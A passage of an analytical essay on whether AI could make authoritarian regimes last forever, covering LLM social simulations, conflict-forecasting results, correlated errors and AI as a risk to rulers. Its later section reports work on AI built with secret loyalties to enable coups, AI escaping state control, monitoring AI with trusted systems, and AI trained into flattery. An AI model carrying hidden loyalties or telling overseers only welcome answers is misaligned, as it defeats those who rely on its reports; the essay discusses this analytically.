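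Tests of collective behaviour are at an earlier stage. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) bases its design on a real voter turnout experiment by Bond and colleagues. Simulated citizens exchange messages over several rounds and then decide whether to vote. The results match real behaviour to some extent but have clear limits. The simulation also assigns larger or smaller versions of GPT-4.1 to citizens partly by education and occupation, so some of the differences between people are built into the design.

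*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) points out that few studies check whether a collective result survives reasonable changes to the instructions, the profiles or the way the agents store memories. If rewording a prompt can make a simulated city rebel, officials can't tell from the simulation whether the real city would. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that most simulations cover short-term cooperation or exchanges between pairs of agents. Such simulations don't capture the years-long decay of authority that often brings regimes down.

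### Ways of falling that nobody imagined

A regime can already think through the dangers it knows about. Simulation would be most valuable if it revealed others.

Research cited in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) found that groups of AI agents in simulations formed coalitions and organised events without being told to. Agents that can reason in ordinary language might find a combination of moves that no official had considered, such as an alliance between bankers and junior officers.

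A simulation can't show the effect of something it leaves out. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a general social simulator, includes a ready-made rebellion scenario in which a government chooses how to repress and citizens decide whether to rebel. The description includes no separate army that might stop fighting and no foreign ally that might be busy elsewhere, so this scenario could not have shown how Assad would fall in 2024.

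More elaborate simulations could include armies, allies and rival factions, but their designers would still have to decide what else mattered. Suppose a regime learned as much from simulated crises as from the steady supply of warnings that gave it a 40% chance of lasting for ever. If the simulations leave out the causes of a tenth of the original 2% annual hazard, a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year remains. The regime then has only about a 6% chance of surviving a thousand years and is certain to fall eventually.

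A simulation may produce many unexpected collapses, most of which may be impossible in reality. Repairing every supposed weakness would be expensive, and some repairs would create new weaknesses. Officials could test minor predictions, such as how shopkeepers will react to a new tax, but they can't safely test whether a predicted mutiny would happen. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* cites warnings that such simulations make speculation look concrete and give decision-makers misplaced confidence.

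### Getting rulers to act

A correct diagnosis makes a regime safer only if its rulers believe it and act on it. AI should help most when the remedy is cheap and threatens nobody important, because rulers are then unlikely to object. For example, *В Китае разработали ИИ для прогнозирования протестов и жалоб населения*, an article in the Russian outlet Nakanune.ru relaying a New York Times story, describes a Chinese system that detects complaints about unpaid wages or bad roads and alerts local officials so they can fix the problem.

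Other remedies could make the regime safer but endanger its current leader. An AI might conclude, for example, that the regime needs a fixed term for its leader, or an army commander popular enough to hold the troops together. The Chinese Communist Party already had a warning of this kind and dropped it, so lack of analysis was not the obstacle.

Unlike a human adviser, an AI has no career to protect, so it could report that a policy had failed even when every official involved wanted to hide the failure. But the ruler or the ruler's staff choose how to train it, and if they reward welcome answers, it may become as reliable a source of flattery as any human adviser. Even a candid forecast can do harm. The UN specialist quoted by The Economist warns that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, which may backfire.

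### New weaknesses

Suppose ten provincial police chiefs each have a 10% chance of misjudging a crisis, independently, and the regime falls if more than half get it wrong. The regime then has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of falling. If all ten rely on the same AI, which also errs 10% of the time, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the chiefs now all make them at the same time. A state that relies on one system might therefore have fewer crises and still be more likely to fall when one comes.

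*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) gives an example of such shared errors. It tested whether language models could predict, for 22 countries, if deaths in armed conflict over the next 30 days would rise more than 30% above their recent level. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases from seven countries whose conflicts get little English-language coverage. GPT-4o predicted no rise in all 120 cases from four heavily covered countries, and missed the five rises that occurred.

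A simple statistical model that used recent casualty figures did better overall, scoring 0.402 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed events and false alarms. Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o scored 0.333. Both language models are old by 2026 standards and received only a country and a date, but their overall scores fell when Nemkova added recent counts of violent events. Newer models may not make this mistake, but any model used across a whole government could still repeat a different mistake everywhere.

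A regime that runs on AI is also vulnerable to whoever controls the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that make a coup possible, or build AI with secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect. They also consider AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. Such AI might protect a party's leader from rivals, but a leader who no longer needed the party could end its rule. Rulers could protect themselves by running several competing systems, much as some divide their armed forces. This would also make shared errors less likely, but the officials in charge of the systems might resent each other, as rival army units do.

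AI may not obey the state. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a work of legal philosophy, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Software moves across borders, so even a powerful security service cannot keep hostile systems out. States control people largely by threatening them, but they cannot imprison an AI, frighten it into confessing, or count on its loyalty to the nation or the party. Veitch also expects AI to leave many citizens redundant and disaffected, and the race to develop it to tie authoritarian economies more closely to global booms and busts.

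Automated forces that pursued a regime's goals would need neither threats nor patriotism to stay loyal, so they would not desert it as Assad's soldiers did in 2024. Researchers at Forethought argue that replacing human supporters with such systems would eliminate coups by the security forces. They suggest testing AI systems in simulated high-stakes situations, examining their internal reasoning and having trusted systems supervise the others.

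This reply depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Forethought's paper acknowledges that nobody has solved it, but says the version needed for stable institutions will probably be easier, because a dominant world power could use slow, expensive methods. An ordinary dictatorship with foreign rivals may have to adopt AI systems before it can trust them.

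Veitch plausibly describes what could go wrong but does not measure how often it will. The harms that Sania and colleagues found in six deployed systems came from the choices of developers, administrators and users, not from machines that had escaped control. For present-day regimes, misuse and misplaced trust are therefore better documented dangers than loss of control over AI, though more autonomous systems could change that.

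### Whether AI speeds learning up on balance

There is good evidence that AI speeds up research, record-keeping and forecasts of familiar kinds of event. But the forecasting results mostly concern the near future, since the resolved questions on ForecastBench skew towards the shortest time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It is still conjecture that AI can find the true causes of regime collapse, that lessons from simulated crises would hold in real ones, and that rulers would act on unwelcome advice.

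For the regime to gain overall, AI must also find weaknesses faster than it creates them. Suppose each new weakness eventually causes one crisis unless the regime finds and repairs it first, and 1 crisis in 11 brings down the regime. The table shows the long-run hazard for different rates of social and technological change.

| New weaknesses arise | Share found before they cause a crisis | Yearly hazard | Survives a century |
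|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 years | None | 0.9% | 40% |
| Every 10 years | 80% | 0.2% | 83% |
| Every 2 years | None | 4.5% | 1% |
| Every 2 years | 80% | 0.9% | 40% |
| Every 2 years | 95% | 0.2% | 80% |

If AI makes new weaknesses arise five times as often, a regime that uses it to find four-fifths of them in advance is no safer than before. Nobody has measured either number for a real government. In every row, the regime eventually falls because it always misses a fixed share of its weaknesses. To last forever, it would have to keep shrinking that share towards zero, faster than AI speeds up the arrival of new weaknesses.
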